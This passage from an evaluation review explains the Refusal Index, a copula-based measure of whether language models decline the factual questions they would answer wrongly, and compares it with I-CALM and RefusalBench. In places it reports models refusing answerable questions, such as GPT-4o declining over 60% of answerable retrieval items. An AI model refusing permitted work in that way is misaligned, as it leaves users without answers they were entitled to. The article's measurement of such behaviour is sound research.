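Pan and colleagues use a Gaussian copula to turn this excess into a correlation. A copula describes how two quantities vary together, separately from how each is distributed. Here, they treat each question as having two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance to answer and one for the question's difficulty. The scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, so plotting them against each other gives an oval cloud that is densest in the middle. The model refuses if reluctance is above one cut-off, and its answer is wrong if difficulty is above another.

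The table fixes both cut-offs. For model A, 30% of questions must lie above the cut-off for reluctance and 52% above the one for difficulty. Only the correlation between the scores, ρ, remains to be found. The higher it is, the narrower the oval and the more questions lie above both cut-offs. A correlation of 0 puts 156 questions there, 0.3 puts 198 and 0.8 about 275. The observed 240 requires a correlation of 0.585. A standard formula converts this to a rank correlation:

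Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Model A's index is 0.57. Model B's is 0, because its error rate is 40% both on the questions it refused and on the rest.

Pan and colleagues describe the first input to the paper's Python function as accuracy on attempted questions, but the code needs right answers as a share of all questions. For model A, entering 0.60 instead of 0.42 gives an index close to 1.

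### Results on 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on five datasets. These are some of the results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Refused | Right, of all questions | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 0.52 (0.45–0.60) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 5% | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 0.42 (0.36–0.49) |
| Qwen3 235B | 36% | 38% | 0.33 (0.30–0.37) |
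| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 0.28 (0.19–0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 0.12 (0.03–0.20) |

Every model scored far below perfect. Both Claude models scored highest, at 0.52. Accuracy accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the index, and a model's family predicted its score better than its size did.

Pan and colleagues also report no strong link between the index and the refusal rate, but their figures for the 16 models give a correlation of about 0.5. This need not be a fault in the measure, since developers who train a model to abstain more often may also teach it which questions to decline.

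To test whether the index stays the same when a model becomes more cautious, the researchers wrote four first-pass prompts that differed in how strongly they encouraged refusal and in how many of the ten worked examples ended in "UNANSWERED" (from none to six). For five models, they computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a score across the prompts divided by its average.

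| Score | Average coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.39 |
| F-score | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 0.19 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |

The index was the most stable score on average, but Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a coefficient of 0.23. That model's published SimpleQA index of 0.25 is also suspect because it lies outside its own 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

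Pan and colleagues also compared the Refusal Index with a measure that takes more computation. They sampled 100 replies to each question, used the share that were not refusals as a confidence score, and computed how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, the resulting AUROC correlated at 0.85 with the Refusal Index, which supports the index. However, the index needs more questions than simpler scores do, about 25% more than the F-score for the same relative precision.

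Models scored lower on the index when the document they were given lacked a usable answer. Pan and colleagues tested five models on FaithEval, a set of questions paired with altered documents. The average index was 0.56 when the document supported a false statement, 0.32 when it lacked the answer and 0.24 when it gave conflicting answers, compared with 0.48 on Wikipedia questions without a document. The two lowest figures are hard to interpret because those questions have no correct answer to grade against. The researchers therefore mixed them in equal numbers with the Wikipedia questions, so each figure depends partly on how often a model refuses one kind of question compared with the other.

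### What the estimate leaves open

The formal definition and the estimate don't measure the same thing. In the definition, a refusal itself counts as an error, so a higher probability of refusal automatically raises the probability of error. Suppose a model would get every question right 60% of the time if it answered, but refuses some questions more often than others for no good reason. If it refuses a question with probability r, its probability of error is

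r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.6r

This rises with r, so the formal definition gives a perfect index of 1. The two-pass estimate is 0, because when the model is forced to answer, it makes as many mistakes on the questions it refused as on those it answered. The estimate is more sensible, and evaluators should use forced answers in the definition too.

The estimate can also be much too low if the model's choices vary from run to run. Suppose that on half of the questions, a model has a 0.4 probability of refusing and a 0.4 probability of being wrong when forced to answer. On the other half, both probabilities are 0.6. Both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, so the true rank correlation is 1. But if refusals and forced errors vary independently between runs, the model will refuse and then wrongly answer only 26% of the questions, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. The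 estimate is then about 0.06. This matters little for a model that almost always makes the same choice on a given question, but refusals can be unstable on questions near the boundary between refusing and answering.

The oval shape is an assumption that the table can't confirm. Pan and colleagues fitted three other copulas and found that the Gaussian one had the best average fit. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a two-by-two table contains only one more number, and copulas of very different shapes can match it exactly. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data* (Grønneberg, Moss and Foldnes, 2020) proves that yes-or-no data alone can't narrow down the correlation between the hidden variables. Knowing how each variable is distributed narrows it to a range. For a rank correlation, the distributions are always known, and the range for model A is −0.60 to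 0.97.

The ends of that range are implausible. For a value of −0.60, the model would have to refuse mostly questions it gets wrong, yet rank the questions within each group almost in reverse. Still, the reported 0.57 depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, found that the range stayed too wide to be informative even when each variable had ten categories instead of two. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) describes this kind of correlation as not very natural unless the data came from something close to a normal distribution. An evaluator who publishes the index should also publish the table, which doesn't require that assumption.

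### Forced answers and policy refusals

The method assumes that a forced answer matches the one the model would have given without being forced. Forcing an answer might instead produce a careless guess, or it might bring out information that the model would otherwise have left out. Pan and colleagues found that answers to the same question under different prompts were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This check covers only questions that the model answered under both prompts, so it is least informative about the questions the model is most likely to refuse. High agreement is also easy to reach on a test where many models are nearly always wrong.

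Some models keep refusing in the second pass, and the grader marks those replies as wrong. This is harmless if it's rare, as Pan and colleagues say it is for most models on their factual questions. Repeated refusals would be a serious problem if they came from policy. Suppose a model declines 300 of 1,000 questions because of a safety rule. It gets 60% of the other 700 right, and would get 60% of the 300 right if it answered them. Its refusals are unrelated to its knowledge, so the index should be 0. But if the model refuses all 300 again, the grader records 300 errors and the estimate is close to 1.

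If the instruction to answer overrides the safety rule, the estimate will correctly be near 0. This low value isn't a flaw in the model, because the safety rule wasn't meant to make it decline questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues restrict the index to factual questions and warn that it may not apply to safety refusals. On a test that mixes the two, an evaluator would have to remove the policy refusals before computing the index.

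### Whether the index ranks models consistently

Pan and colleagues ranked the models in eight settings: the four prompts on SimpleQA and four tests of made-up answers. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same order. W was 0.47 for the Refusal Index, well below 0.86 for the refusal rate and 0.90 for the F-score. Random rankings gave 0.25.

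They reply that the other scores are consistent because of accuracy and caution, which differ greatly between models and change little between tests. To remove these influences, they subtracted the part of each score that a steadily rising or falling function of accuracy and refusal rate could predict. Kendall's W then fell to 0.39 for the F-score and 0.30 for the refusal rate, compared with 0.49 for the Refusal Index. When they removed only the effect of the refusal rate, however, W was 0.35 for the index and 0.48 for the F-score.

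The reply is fair, since a ranking by refusal rate can be consistent and still measure only caution. But the consistency of the index's own rankings is still about 0.5, so a model's rank on one test is a weak guide to its rank on another. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' description of the index as a stable, intrinsic property of a model.

### A simpler score from forced answers

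Forced answers can also be scored without a copula. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use the same two steps and compute Youden's J:

J = share of would-be errors refused − share of would-be right answers refused

For model A, J is 240/520 − 60/480, or 0.34. J requires no assumption about hidden scores, but it depends on the refusal rate. If model A kept its index of 0.57 under the Gaussian model, its J would be 0.15 if it refused 10% of the questions instead of 30%, and 0.40 if it refused 50%.

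Zong and colleagues tested prompts on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. A simple prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their own prompt asked the model to state its confidence, listed principles such as truthfulness and humility, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The table adds the Refusal Index, calculated from the published rates with Pan and colleagues' formula.

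| Model and prompt | Refused | J | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, simple prompt | 71% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 44% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, simple prompt | 30% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, full prompt | 29% | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Gemini refused almost equally often under both prompts, but its refusals were better targeted under the full one. A prompt can therefore change the quality of refusals as well as their number, so the Refusal Index measures a model together with its prompt. The index may have stayed stable across the four prompts Pan and colleagues used because those prompts differed little except in how much they encouraged refusal.

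The same experiments give some evidence on whether models follow a stated penalty, which Kalai and colleagues left open. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was almost certain, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best policy was never to answer, yet the model still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of. Stating a penalty is therefore an unreliable way to give different models the same threshold.

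### When the documents determine the right refusal

Evaluators don't have to force a model to answer if they know in advance which questions it should decline. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for retrieval, where a model must answer from documents supplied with the question. It is also called *RefusalBench* but is unrelated to the biology benchmark. They started with questions that leading models could answer, then altered the question or documents in one of six ways, such as removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. A mild alteration leaves the question answerable, so refusing is a mistake, but after a stronger one the model should decline and give a code for the reason.

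When each question came with a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right refusal code in 73.0% of the cases that called for one. With several documents, it did so in only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. To be counted as right, a model had to both notice the problem and name it correctly. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable questions and named the right reason in 54.1% of cases. Models often chose "missing information" when the problem was something else.

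Unlike the Refusal Index, this test gives direct evidence about the reason for a refusal. It can also penalise an unnecessary refusal without determining what the model would have answered. But the correct response depends on the documents, not on the model's knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that the model would decline an obscure question when it has no documents. The flaws are also artificial, and Muhamed and colleagues caution that real documents can be incomplete or contradictory in subtler ways.
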